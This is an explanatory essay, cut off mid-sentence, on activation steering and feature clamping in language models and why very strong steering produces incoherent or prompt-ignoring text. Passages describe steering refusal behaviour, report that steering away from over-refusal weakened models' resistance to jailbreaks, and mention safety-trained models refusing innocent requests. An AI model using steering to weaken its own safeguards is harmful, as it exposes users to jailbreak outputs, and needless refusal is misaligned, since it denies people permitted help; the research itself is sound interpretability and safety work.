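# Very strong interventions on language models and the limits of high-level descriptions

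## What is being tested when a model is steered?

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by altering its activations, the numbers it computes as it runs. The prompt and the trained weights stay the same. Researchers use steering to induce or suppress behaviours, such as refusing a request or writing in a cheerful tone. They also use it to test what an internal state does. If changing the state changes the output in the expected way, that is some evidence about what the state does. Gentle steering usually leaves the text fluent, but very strong steering can make a model repeat itself, ignore its prompt or produce nonsense.

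Those breakdowns matter to an argument about how to describe language models. People who want to predict a model's behavior without running it tend to describe it in terms of either beliefs and desires or internal features and circuits. When a heavily steered model produces gibberish, it isn't clear whether one or both kinds of description have failed, or whether anyone should have expected either to work.

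### Activations and steering vectors

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Given the prompt "New Orleans is in", an example from *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024), a good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability and "banana" a low one. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of many thousands of numbers, and updates that vector through a long series of layers. Within a layer, attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and then a simple neural network processes each token's vector separately. The final prediction depends only on the last token's vector at the last layer, so any relevant information in the prompt has to reach that vector by then.

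The vector at a given layer and token position is called an activation. Each layer adds its output to the vector it receives and passes the sum on. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. *Transformer Dynamics* (2025) describes it as the core information channel between successive layers. This also makes it a convenient place to intervene, since a change at one layer can affect everything the model computes afterwards.

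To steer, one needs a direction in which to push. The usual recipe is a difference of means, which *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) sets out in its standard form. Suppose the behaviour of interest is flattery. The experimenter collects N prompts, each with one response that flatters and one that does not, runs the model on both versions, and records the activations a⁺ and a⁻ at a chosen layer. The steering vector is the average difference:

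v = (1/N) Σ (aᵢ⁺ − aᵢ⁻)

Averaging matters because any single pair of responses differs in many ways that have nothing to do with flattery, and over many pairs much of that washes out. An early method called Activation Addition relied on just one pair, as *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) recounts, before researchers moved to averages over several prompts. With v in hand, the experimenter runs the model on a new prompt and changes the activation at the chosen layer:

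h ← h + αv

Here h is the current activation and α is the steering strength. A positive α pushes the model towards the behaviour, and a negative α pushes it away. The remaining layers then run as usual on the altered vector.

A value of α means little without its scale. *Steering Awareness* (2025) deliberately leaves its vectors at whatever length the data gave them, so α = 4 means four times an arbitrary length. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) measures the size of the intervention as a fraction of the activation's length, and tries values from 0 to 1. It does this because activation lengths differ a good deal between layers and model families, so one fixed α can be negligible in one place and overwhelming in another. Comparing "strong" interventions across papers therefore requires first checking how each paper scales α.

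### Clamping a feature beyond its natural range

A steering vector is one direction built for one purpose, but researchers can also look for a dictionary of directions at once. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, did this for Claude 3 Sonnet, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions from a very long list. Each entry on the list is called a feature, and its strength on any given token is usually zero. One feature they examined responds to descriptions of, or references to, the Golden Gate Bridge. When Anthropic turned this feature up, the model's replies began to focus on the bridge, according to the company's *Golden Gate Claude*.

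One way to turn a feature up is to clamp it, which means forcing it to a chosen value regardless of the text. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) identifies features that mediate refusal in Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, and clamps them at high values, which makes the model more likely to refuse unsafe prompts. Clamping differs slightly from adding αv, which moves every activation by the same amount. A clamp fixes the feature's final value, so the size of the change depends on the feature's starting value.

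Suppose a feature's natural range, the values it takes on ordinary text, is 0 to 8. It is at 0 on most tokens and gets near 8 only in passages about its subject. If an experimenter clamps it to 80, the clamp adds between 72 and 80 units of the feature's direction to the activation, depending on the feature's original value. This puts the activation ten times further along that direction than ordinary text ever does. Training adjusted the later layers to handle values up to about 8, but it did not determine how they should respond to 80. An activation like this, which ordinary inputs would almost never produce, is off-distribution.

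However, a model can be in an unusual state even when the steered feature stays within its natural range. A value of 6 for the bridge feature is ordinary in a passage about San Francisco. But if we clamp the feature to 6 on every token of a lentil soup recipe, it is active alongside the features that go with lentils, a combination the model would hardly ever reach unaided. Being off-distribution is therefore a matter of degree, and a feature's range captures only part of it.

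### Dennett's three stances

In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) gave a well-known philosophical defence of describing machines in mental terms and explained when such descriptions should stop working. He distinguished three strategies for predicting what a system will do.

Taking the physical stance means finding out what a thing is made of and applying the laws of physics. This always works in principle but is seldom practical for anything complicated. Taking the design stance means assuming the thing will do what its maker designed it to do, whatever it is made of. Most people can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it has brass wheels or silicon chips. Taking the intentional stance means treating the thing as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose, then what it ought to want, and predict that it will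 act on those beliefs to get what it wants.

Dennett claimed that any system whose behaviour can be predicted reliably and extensively with this last strategy is a believer in the fullest sense of the word. A lectern does not qualify, because saying that it wants to stay where it is adds no predictive power. Everyone already knew that it would not move.

Dennett acknowledged that the shortcuts stop working in some conditions. If the alarm clock is filled with liquid helium, the design stance can't predict what happens next, and one has to go back to physics. The intentional stance has similar limits, since people tire, malfunction and contradict themselves. He compared such cases to a partly melted audio amplifier, which has no obvious wiring diagram. In the worst cases, he thought, there is no fact of the matter about exactly what the person believes, although there are objective facts about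 when and why this happens. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, a summary of the chapter for readers interested in AI, applies machine-learning terms and says the stance will fail under certain kinds of distributional shift, meaning a move to conditions unlike the usual ones.

### Low-level, mechanistic and mental descriptions

The low-level description of a language model is the network itself, with every weight and activation. It is the most detailed description of interest here, and we use it to predict the output by running the network. Mechanistic and mental descriptions are both much smaller. A mechanistic description uses features, circuits (groups of components that together carry out a step of a computation) or simple laws of the architecture. A mental description uses beliefs, desires, emotions or similar states. The mechanistic kind resembles Dennett's design stance, though the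 features in a language model came from training rather than design, and researchers had to find them.

The low-level description predicts the output under any intervention, however strong, because making the prediction is the same as running the experiment. One changes the activation, runs the remaining layers and reads off the result. This gives the correct answers for testing high-level descriptions, but it isn't an alternative to them, because they aim to get a good part of the answer from far less information.

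Dennett made a similar point with a story about Martians who can predict a stockbroker's every movement from physics alone. If they don't see that he could have dialed in the same order for 500 shares with countless other finger movements, they have missed a real pattern. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) applies this idea to AI, arguing that an account of only a system's low-level algorithms would not adequately capture its capacities as an agent.

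The interesting comparison is between mechanistic and mental descriptions of the model. If someone raises the bridge feature moderately and asks the model for weekend plans, the mental description, "It is preoccupied with the bridge," predicts that it will suggest a walk across the bridge. The mechanistic description, "The feature makes words about San Francisco more probable," predicts something similar. If the feature is raised to 80 and the model repeats one word over and over, preoccupation no longer seems to explain much, and it's an open question whether the mechanistic description explains the output any better.

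### Should a mental description survive changes inside?

Many researchers think that a good description of a mind should predict what happens when someone changes its inner states. Herrmann and Levinstein build this into their account of belief. They propose that an internal representation counts as belief-like to the degree that it is accurate, coherent, uniform across topics and used by the model in producing its output. Intervening on the representation is the natural way to test whether the model uses it. They imagine a model that has just recommended an umbrella for a rainy day. If an experimenter pushes its internal representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity, and the model now recommends a newspaper, the representation was functioning as a belief. They look inside the model because the usual methods for people, such as measuring confidence by offering a dollar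 for a right answer, fail here.

The philosopher David Chalmers (2025) similarly argues in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that one clue to what an internal state represents is what it causes. He cites a network that learned to play the board game Othello. When researchers changed the activity pattern for a black tile on one square into the pattern for a white tile, the network's moves became more suitable for a board with a white tile there. This is better evidence than a mere change in output, which almost any disturbance would cause, because the moves changed in the particular way we would expect if the network had a new belief about the board.

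Others hold that the intentional stance was only ever meant to predict behaviour in ordinary circumstances. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) quotes a related definition from the philosophers Goldstein and Lederman: a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough. This definition doesn't mention inner states. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) notes that, under the intentional stance, an explicit inner representation might be enough for a belief, but a system could have the belief without one. For someone who holds this view, steering is rather like moving an alarm clock's gears by hand. If descriptions of the system's beliefs then predict its behaviour badly, that doesn't count against them, because they were never meant to cover such interventions.

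Chalmers counts Dennett among the philosophers who interpret minds from behaviour, which is broadly fair, but *True Believers* separates two empirical claims. The first is that belief talk picks out a real pattern in what people do, which Dennett thought was beyond serious doubt. The second is that a roughly matching pattern exists inside the brain and produces the behaviour. He thought there were decent but not overwhelming reasons to accept this, and he insisted that doubting it was no reason to doubt the pattern in behaviour. Steering experiments bear mostly on the second claim. When an edit produces exactly the behaviour of a changed belief, something in the network corresponds to belief. When an edit produces nonsense, perhaps nothing in the network does, or perhaps the edit was a bad one. In either case, the model's behaviour without the edit is as predictable as it was before.

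Even the behavioural view has to test a description against some hypothetical variations. The stockbroker example works only because the pattern would have held if he had dialled differently. A description that fitted only what actually happened would be as useless as saying that the lectern wants to stay put. The disagreement is over which kinds of variation the test should include.

### Friedman and Duede's objection

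In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) make the most direct attack on reading beliefs off a model's internals. They criticize a common procedure in which a researcher picks out an inner representation, checks it against a list of things that beliefs (or desires, or intentions) typically do, and concludes that it is a belief if it passes. They call such methods "too fragile" to deliver the results researchers need.

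Friedman and Duede's main example is the difference between believing something and accepting it. A lawyer may accept for the length of a trial that a client is innocent, and plan accordingly, without believing it. Acceptance guides action, fits with other commitments and occurs across many subjects, so an inner state could pass the usual tests for belief and still be acceptance. Telling the two apart requires observing the state as circumstances change, because acceptance shifts with the practical stakes, while belief changes only in response to evidence. Friedman and Duede doubt that current probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a property such as truth off a model's activations, can make a distinction this fine. They also worry that a supposed representation of truth might track something like "widely believed by experts", since the two labels agree on most sentences.

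Their remedy is to study behaviour across many contexts by varying the prompt, the standing instructions, the tools available or how much earlier conversation the model retains. They cite neuroscience research on weakly electric fish, which sense their surroundings through electric fields. Scientists had been applying signals across the whole fish. They realised that prey produce narrow, local signals only after observing the fish catch prey. When they applied local signals instead, they discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

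The objection seriously undermines any claim about belief that depends on steering a model under one kind of prompt. It is less effective against intervention in general, because an experimenter could steer the same representation while varying the stakes and the evidence, and see whether the model's behaviour follows the pattern of belief or of acceptance. Friedman and Duede's approach allows for this, since they want to combine mechanistic tools with behavioural study. But they don't settle whether forcing an activation creates one more context in which to observe the model. The variations they list are mostly things that could happen to a model in use, while a feature at ten times its maximum is not. They also warn that behaviour in one context may not carry over to another, which makes it hard to know what the model's behaviour in such a state could reveal about its behaviour in other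 contexts.

*What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) points out that when a prediction about an intervention fails, the model of the system may be wrong, or people may disagree about which intervention took place. At moderate strengths, "we made the model think about the bridge more" might be a reasonable account of the bridge experiment. At a strength of 80, a defender of mental description can reply that the intervention didn't strengthen a thought, because it filled a layer with a signal that no thought ever produces. A defender of features can reply similarly, because researchers worked out what the feature stands for from values between 0 and 8. Both replies have some merit, but if they are always allowed, no result from a strong intervention could count against any description. It remains an open question whether a description's failure counts against it when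 the model would never enter the tested state by itself.

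## What happens to the text as steering gets stronger?

As steering gets stronger, the model's text goes from fluent to nonsensical, with false statements and broken sentences becoming more common in between. The strengths at which this happens vary a lot with the model, the property being steered and where in the model researchers intervene.

### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

The best-known example is from *Scaling Monosemanticity* (May 2024), which clamped Claude 3 Sonnet's Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times the highest value observed in the text used to train the sparse autoencoder. The clamp was applied at the model's middle layer, on every token. Asked about its physical form, the unsteered model usually answers that it is an AI and has none. According to Anthropic's summary of the work, the clamped model replied, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge… my physical form is the iconic bridge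 itself".

That answer is false, but it is grammatical and addresses the question. Clamping the real bridge feature to ten times its maximum disrupted the text less than the same multiple did in the invented example, where the model repeated one word when a feature was clamped to 80.

The public had 24 hours to try a version of the model with the feature turned up. Anthropic reported that when a user asked how to spend $10, the model suggested driving across the bridge and paying the toll. When asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day. The programmer Simon Willison asked Anthropic's demo to name a pet pelican, and its first suggestion was "Golden Gate", partly because of "beautiful suspension cables".

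The text also stayed readable with other features set to several times their maximum. With a feature for coding errors set to three times its maximum, the model invented an error message for a program that had no bug. With a feature for addition set to five times its maximum, and given a function that multiplies 1 by 2, the model answered 3 and explained that the function returns the sum of its inputs, which is consistent with the answer but wrong about the code.

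The researchers typically set features to between −10 and 10 times their maximum, and found that they usually had to leave the observed range to get interesting results. At around 100 times the maximum, in either direction, the model typically produced nonsense, such as one token repeated indefinitely. This is a general observation, and the examples have no coherence scores, so they don't show at what strength the text breaks down for the bridge feature or any other.

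According to *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, text that activates the bridge feature at a median level is irrelevant to the bridge when rated by the method in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. If so, clamping the feature at ten times its maximum supports the label "Golden Gate Bridge" only for very high values. It provides little evidence about what the feature does at the levels where it usually operates.

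### Steering summaries from mild to extreme

In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2026) later steered thirteen models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families as they summarised chat conversations, news articles and scientific papers. They built difference-of-means vectors for topic, sentiment, toxicity and readability, using 100 pairs of contrasting texts for most of these properties. They tested eleven strengths from −5 to 5, usually on 250 texts per setting. A strength of 1 adds the average difference between, say, positive and negative sentences, and a strength of 5 adds five times that.

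Steering controlled topic, sentiment and readability well at moderate strengths. Beyond a strength of about 2 in either direction, text quality dropped substantially in all the models, though less in larger ones. Braun and colleagues report that the model first makes up facts that suit the steering, such as happy events in a positive summary, and at higher strengths repeats words associated with the steering direction.

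GPT-5 mini, a language model, also graded 250 summaries from 0 to 1 at each steering strength. The steering was apparently for readability, since the simplicity score follows the strength closely until the text breaks down. The last column is the share of distinct word pairs in the text, so a low value means a lot of repetition.

| Steering strength | Faithfulness to source | Fluency | Simplicity | Distinct word pairs |
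|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.02 | 0.42 |
| −2 | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.06 | 0.60 |
| −1 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.17 | 0.86 |
| 0 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| 1.5 | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.94 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.53 | 0.44 |

Most of the damage occurs between strengths of 1 and 2, where fluency falls from 0.93 to less than half that. By 5, the summaries score lower even for simplicity, the intended effect, than they did without steering. Fluency also falls faster than faithfulness, which doesn't fit the two-stage account very well. Which falls faster may depend on the property being steered, because changing a summary's style is less likely to distort its facts than changing its mood.

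Summaries steered for sentiment also contradicted their source articles more often. The researchers checked 25 news summaries per setting. With Llama's 1-billion-parameter model, they found 4 contradictions without steering, 10 with sentiment steered to −1.5, and 9 at +1.5. For readability, the counts were 4, 7 and 5. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, contradictions rose from 1 to 3 and 4 under sentiment steering and hardly changed under readability steering. Some of these differences could be chance with samples this small, but the increase for sentiment appears in both models and both directions.

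Toxicity behaved differently from the other properties. Llama 8B, which had been through safety training, produced almost no toxic text until the steering strength reached about 2, and by then its summaries were becoming incoherent. Steering alone never reliably produced a coherent toxic summary. When the prompt also asked for toxic language, moderate steering was enough to produce it without the text breaking down completely, so the models were able to write toxic summaries.

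### Amplifying a trait and suppressing it

Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, compared steering toward a persona with steering away from it in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They tested six personas: evil, sycophantic, hallucinating, humorous, passionate and "loser" (chronically defeatist). They derived each persona's vector from the difference between prompts that ask for the trait and neutral prompts, then added or subtracted it while the model answered questions not used to build the vector. GPT-4.1 mini graded each reply from 0 to 100 for the trait and, separately, for coherence.

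Strong enough steering made the text less coherent, whether it amplified a trait or suppressed it. For all six personas in both models, coherence fell at smaller strengths and more steeply when the trait was amplified. Suppressing one of these traits moves the model towards the way it normally replies, while amplifying it moves the model further away.

The sign of α is arbitrary, since researchers choose which end of a scale to call positive. In the readability scores above, the two directions look about equally harmful, with fluency at 0.38 when α is −2 and 0.45 when α is 2. The model wouldn't write very dense or very simple prose by default, so perhaps neither direction is safe.

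Where the model was steered also made a large difference. Izawa and colleagues identified three attention heads (parallel units within a layer that move information between tokens) in each model that contribute strongly to all six personas. They then measured how much of a trait they could induce while keeping coherence at 80 or above. For the humorous persona in Qwen, steering the residual stream gave an average trait score of 17.8, and steering only the three heads gave 60.7. Steering the heads worked best in 20 of 24 comparisons across the two models. Three of the four exceptions were attempts to amplify the safety-related personas in Llama, and the other was in Qwen. A steering strength that ruins the text at one site may therefore leave it coherent at another, even if the trait is equally pronounced.

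### How researchers measure incoherence

All of these results depend on some measure of coherence, and the common ones fail in different ways.

Judge scores come closest to what a reader would notice. Izawa and colleagues found theirs consistent with human ratings, but their coherence score combines clarity, confusion and hallucination, so it can fall when the model invents a plausible fact or when it stops making sense. Successful steering toward the hallucinating persona should therefore lower the score. This can't explain the whole asymmetry, because the humorous and passionate personas show it too. Braun and colleagues had their judge score faithfulness and fluency separately, which makes the two kinds of failure easier to distinguish.

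Cross-entropy measures how surprising a text is to a language model. Researchers feed the steered output back into the unsteered model and average the negative log-probability of each token:

H = −(1/T) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here T is the number of tokens scored and p is the probability the unsteered model gives to each one. Many papers report perplexity, which is e raised to the power H. Scrambled sentences score badly on perplexity, but a long run of one word can score well, because after twenty copies the twenty-first is easy to predict. A well-written reply can also score badly because it is out of character. In Izawa and colleagues' tests on Qwen, perplexity worsened by similar amounts in both directions, although coherence collapsed much sooner in one of them. In Llama, perplexity followed coherence more closely, but not exactly.

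Distinct-2, the measure in the table above, is a simpler measure that tracks repetition by dividing the number of distinct word pairs by the total number of word pairs. The word "and" written twenty times has nineteen pairs but only one distinct pair, so it scores about 0.05. Distinct-2 was the quickest of Braun and colleagues' fluency measures to respond at moderate strengths. But it can't detect a false statement or a fluent paragraph on the wrong subject. Plain writing also scores slightly lower, since a smaller vocabulary leads to more repetition.

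Summaries can also be checked against ones written by people. Scores for shared wording or meaning will fall when the model's summary departs from the article's content. They may also fall when steering changes the tone as intended, because the human summaries are mostly neutral.

General benchmarks were the least useful warning that coherence was failing. Izawa and colleagues found that scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, changed by at most 0.5% for every persona except the hallucinating one, even at strengths where coherence had already collapsed. Presumably a model can still pick the right letter when it can no longer write a sensible paragraph. Scores on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, declined somewhat, but only after coherence had fallen.

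Steered text can score high on the target property and still be incoherent. When Llama 1B was steered toward toxicity at a strength of 5, one of its summaries was a single swear word repeated to the end. A toxicity classifier would probably rate that output as highly toxic, even though it doesn't summarize anything.

### Side effects on related behaviour

Steering can also have unintended effects while the text remains fluent. Braun and colleagues checked for these by scoring each summary on the properties they weren't steering. These properties mostly stayed the same until the text degraded. The main exception was that toxicity steering made summaries more negative, although steering towards negative sentiment did not make them more toxic.

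In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé examined the question more closely, for a case where side effects could do harm. Safety-trained models sometimes refuse innocent requests, such as one for instructions on making a prop knife for a play. Researchers can steer a model to refuse these less often, but ideally it should still refuse dangerous requests. Goyal and Daumé distinguish three things that an intervention should not change: general ability, including fluency; closely related behaviour, here refusing harmful requests; and that same behaviour under unusual conditions, which they tested with jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards).

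Researchers tested five steering methods, each set up to preserve refusals of harmful requests, on four models of up to 8 billion parameters. Knowledge and mathematics scores mostly changed by a few points, though one method badly damaged Qwen. Steering also mostly preserved safety on plainly harmful requests, but it made the models less safe against jailbreaks in all twenty combinations of model and method.

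An experimenter who read only the replies to ordinary prompts would have missed this. It also complicates any claim that steering made just one change to a model, such as making it less likely to refuse innocent requests, because some of the change appears only under a different kind of prompt. Goyal and Daumé found that earlier steering papers almost never checked for this. Most tested fluency or benchmark performance, and a few tested closely related behaviour.

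### Three outcomes of steering

The results fall roughly into three groups, and Braun and colleagues' summaries provide an example of each.

| Outcome | Intervention | Sample |
|---|---|---|
| Coherent text with the intended change | Qwen 3 32B, positive sentiment, strength 1 | "Their plan for drinks later in the week adds a friendly, hopeful touch" |
| Coherent text with an unintended change | Llama 3.2 1B, positive sentiment, strength 1.5 | "was praised for its efforts to reassure passengers" |
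| Text that no longer answers the prompt | Llama 3.2 1B, away from toxicity, strength −5 | "and and thoughtful and and and and and" |

The plan for drinks also appears in the unsteered summary, so steering changed the tone but kept the fact. The passengers in the next sample are Finnair's. Without steering, the model wrote that criticism on social media had forced the airline to backtrack on its claims about flying over Ukraine. The steered version is cheerful, as intended, but it turns the criticism into praise. The last sample keeps nothing from the article, which was about household energy bills.

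Whether a steered text counts as a success or a side effect depends on the experimenter's goal. Goyal and Daumé point out that the goal in AxBench, a large steering benchmark, is for the model to mention a concept even where it is irrelevant or makes no sense. By that standard, advice to spend $10 on a bridge toll is a success, but someone who only wanted the model to be better informed about San Francisco would call it a side effect.

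A single reply can also move from one group to another. When Braun and colleagues steered Llama 1B towards toxicity at a strength of 1.5, its summary of the energy article began with recognisable figures on household spending. It then insulted the statistics office, twice called the article a joke, and ended in a string of unrelated years. The group of texts that no longer answer the prompt would also include a fluent, non-repetitive paragraph about something else, which neither Distinct-2 nor cross-entropy would reliably detect.

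## Why does extreme steering make a model ignore its prompt?

Before each step of its computation, a language model rescales its activations to a standard length, so the step receives an activation's direction but not its size. Steering adds the same vector whatever the prompt. If that vector is large enough, every activation ends up pointing in the same direction, and the prompt can no longer affect the output. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau prove this in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*. They also derive how the probabilities of individual words change as steering gets stronger, using a model far simpler than a real language model.

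### Steering in a simplified model

The simplified model learns an artificial language in which each concept is a set of words and no word belongs to two concepts. Every context (the text so far) uses words from a single concept. The probability of the next word depends only on that concept, and each word is most likely after a context from its own concept. Taimeskhanov and colleagues acknowledge that real text isn't like this, but the setting isolates the effect of steering strength.

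The model stores a vector h for each context and multiplies it by a matrix W, which gives every word a score called a logit. It has no attention and no stack of layers. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The last assumption is that training succeeded completely, so the model's probabilities match the frequencies in its training text.

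The steering vector v is the usual difference of means. Because the model is linear up to the softmax, adding αv to h adds αM(z) to the logit of each word z. Here M(z) is the word's average log-probability in contexts with the target concept, minus its average log-probability in the contrasting contexts. Steering therefore multiplies each original probability by an exponential factor and rescales the results so that they sum to 1:

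p(z | c, α) = p(z | c) exp(αM(z)) / Σ p(z′ | c) exp(αM(z′))

M is positive for words in the target concept and zero or negative for the rest. Suppose someone steers a model towards bridges while it writes a recipe, and only three words can come next: "bridge" (M = 2), "river" (M = 1) and "lentils" (M = −1).

| α | bridge | river | lentils |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 4% | 95% |
| 1 | 14% | 20% | 66% |
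| 2 | 56% | 30% | 13% |
| 3 | 83% | 16% | 1% |
| 5 | 97% | 3% | 0% |

The probability of "river" rises and then falls, even though the word belongs to the target concept. A word gains probability only while its M is above the average M of the words the model would currently choose. As steering gets stronger, that average rises past the M of each word in turn, except those with the highest M. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that the probabilities of most words rise and then fall, and that words outside the concept peak earlier than words inside it.

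The concept as a whole behaves more simply. "Bridge" and "river" together climb from 5% to 34%, 87% and 99%. The proof shows that this total always rises with α, along a roughly S-shaped curve, or sigmoid. Any other concept that contains neither the highest nor the lowest value of M ends up with a probability of zero. (The paper's prose describes such concepts as returning to their unsteered probability, but the theorem gives zero.)

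Steering also makes the model worse at predicting ordinary text. Near α = 0, the increase in cross-entropy is

ΔCE ≈ ½ α² × (average variance of M)

where the variance is over the words that the unsteered model might choose next. There is no term in α alone, because a perfectly trained model already has the lowest cross-entropy it can reach, and a tiny step away from a minimum costs very little. Doubling a small α quadruples the damage. Further out, the simplified model's cross-entropy would keep rising roughly in proportion to α. In real models it levels off, because they normalise their activations and the simplified model does not.

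### How normalisation removes the prompt

A common form of normalisation divides a vector by its length and multiplies it by a constant:

LN(x) = √d · x / ‖x‖

Here d is the number of coordinates. Models also multiply each coordinate by a learned constant, which doesn't affect the argument. Doubling x leaves LN(x) unchanged.

Suppose an experimenter adds αv to the residual stream at some layer. The final activation is then

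h + αv + R(α)

where h is the activation before steering and R(α) is everything that the later layers add. R(α) changes with α, but it can't grow without limit. Each later layer normalises the activations it receives, so its inputs have a bounded size and so do its outputs. A fixed number of bounded outputs has a bounded sum.

The model then normalises the final activation and multiplies it by the output matrix W to get the logits. Since normalisation ignores length, we can divide everything inside it by α, for positive α, without changing the result:

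logits = LN(h + αv + R(α)) Wᵀ = LN(v + (h + R(α))/α) Wᵀ

As α grows, the fraction shrinks to zero, and the logits tend to

LN(v) Wᵀ

The prompt could affect the logits only through h and R(α), and both have dropped out. Steering strongly in the opposite direction gives LN(−v)Wᵀ, which doesn't depend on the prompt either.

The proof requires a non-zero steering vector at every position. If an experimenter steers the prompt's tokens but not the newly written ones, the law determines only the first new token, and later ones can still depend on the prompt. The law also doesn't specify a value of α at which the prompt stops mattering. The prompt's remaining influence depends on the length of h + R(α) relative to that of αv, which varies between models and layers.

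### A worked example with two prompts

A two-dimensional example shows how strong steering reduces the prompt's effect. To keep R(α) at zero, we steer just before the output, where the model scales every activation to length √2. Asking the model for the capital of France produces the activation (3, 0), and asking for the capital of Italy produces (−3, 0). The steering vector is (0, 1), and the output vectors are (4, 0) for "Paris", (−4, 0) for "Rome" and (0, 4) for "bridge". A word's logit is the dot product of its output vector with the scaled activation.

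At α = 3, for example, the French prompt's activation becomes (3, 3), which scales to (1, 1). The logits are 4 for "Paris", −4 for "Rome" and 4 for "bridge", so "Paris" and "bridge" split nearly all the probability equally. The table gives the French prompt's results at other strengths.

| α | Scaled activation | Paris | Rome | bridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1.41, 0) | 99.7% | under 0.1% | 0.3% |
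| 3 | (1, 1) | 50.0% | under 0.1% | 50.0% |
| 10 | (0.41, 1.35) | 2.2% | 0.1% | 97.7% |
| 30 | (0.14, 1.41) | 0.6% | 0.2% | 99.2% |
| Limit | (0, 1.41) | 0.3% | 0.3% | 99.3% |

The Italian prompt gives the same numbers with "Paris" and "Rome" exchanged. At α = 0 the model gives the two prompts different, correct answers. At α = 3 its answers to each prompt are split evenly between the correct city and "bridge", and at α = 30 it answers "bridge" to both about 99% of the time.

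The model's preference for Paris over Rome also disappears because of normalisation. Without it, the logits for the two cities would stay at 12 and −12 whatever the value of α, and "Paris" would remain billions of times likelier than "Rome" even as both became negligible. Normalisation also keeps the logit for "bridge" from exceeding 4√2, or about 5.7, so its probability levels off at 99.3%. In a real model, the limiting probability may be spread more evenly over many words.

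### Tests on eleven models

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested their predictions on eleven models, from a one-layer network with 9 million parameters to a version of Qwen 3 with 8 billion. They built steering vectors for twelve concepts, including joy, evil, medicine and coding. In the main experiments, they built each vector by comparing 500 responses displaying the concept with 500 texts that the model wrote from an empty prompt.

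The probabilities of the eight most likely next tokens at α = 200 were traced from α = 0 to look for the predicted rise and fall. Most rose and then fell, and a few came to dominate. The ten most likely tokens at α = 200 included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter" for joy, "cardiovascular" and "neurological" for medicine, and "algebra" and "Pythagorean" for maths. These are selected examples from several models.

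Under the limit law, such words appear because their output vectors best match the direction of the steering vector. The law doesn't guarantee that the words will suit the concept. When the researchers steered early layers, fewer of the top tokens were related to the concept, perhaps because vectors from those layers don't line up as well with the output vectors. The simplified model also did poorly at predicting which tokens would dominate. The dominant tokens had the most extreme values of M when the researchers steered the final layer, but generally not when they steered intermediate layers.

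To test for the sigmoid, the researchers sampled 32 completions for each of twelve prompts, and another language model judged whether the concept was present. Most of the curves were S-shaped. In some exceptions, a punctuation mark became the most likely token. In another, the curve showed a false early rise because the judge counted words such as "cold" and "sad" as evil. The original instructions accepted any related word, even in a nonsensical sentence, and stricter instructions removed most of the false rise.

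Cross-entropy on a million tokens of web text was U-shaped around zero steering strength in every model and levelled off at large strengths in both directions. A model that ignores its prompt has to produce a plateau like this, but a plateau alone doesn't prove that the model is ignoring its prompt. Comparing next-token probabilities for many different prompts at the same α would be a more direct test.

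### Why the text repeats

A model normally writes one token, adds it to the context and computes a new set of probabilities. At the limit of steering strength, the new token doesn't change the probabilities, so they are the same at every step. The text then depends on how the software picks tokens.

Suppose steering with a vector for joy fixes the next-token probabilities at 40% for "happiness", 35% for "joyful" and 25% for "laughter". Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token, so it repeats "happiness" until generation is stopped. Sampling picks tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, so it might produce "joyful happiness laughter happiness". These words are related, but each is chosen independently of the ones before it, and no grammar connects them. If one token has nearly all the probability, as "bridge" does in the worked example, sampling also produces long runs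 of a single word.

This matches the endlessly repeated token that Anthropic reported when it set features in Claude 3 Sonnet to around 100 times their maximum. Unsteered models also get stuck in loops, but for other reasons. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) describes two kinds of explanation, one based on repetition in the training text and the other on circuits that copy earlier words. According to research reviewed in *Repetitions are not all alike* (2025), each repetition in an ordinary loop also tends to make the next one more likely. This can happen only if the model is still using its context.

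Editing the model's output is a simple way to test for this difference. *FOCUS & RePAIR* (2026) reports that changing a token or two at the start of an ordinary loop can often prevent it. At the steering limit, this wouldn't help, because the model would return to the same probabilities at the next step. With fixed probabilities, greedy decoding can also only repeat a single token. If a steered model repeats a whole phrase under greedy decoding, it must still be responding to what it has just written, so it hasn't reached the limit.

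### Text breaks down before the limit

Liu (2026), in *Leverage Is Not Reach*, reached a similar account by steering with single neurons. Each neuron adds a fixed direction to the residual stream, much as a steering vector does. Liu measured the size of the push as g, the length of the added vector divided by the length of the existing activation. The two are usually almost perpendicular, so basic trigonometry gives the cosine of the angle between the steered activation and the neuron's direction:

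alignment = g / √(1 + g²)

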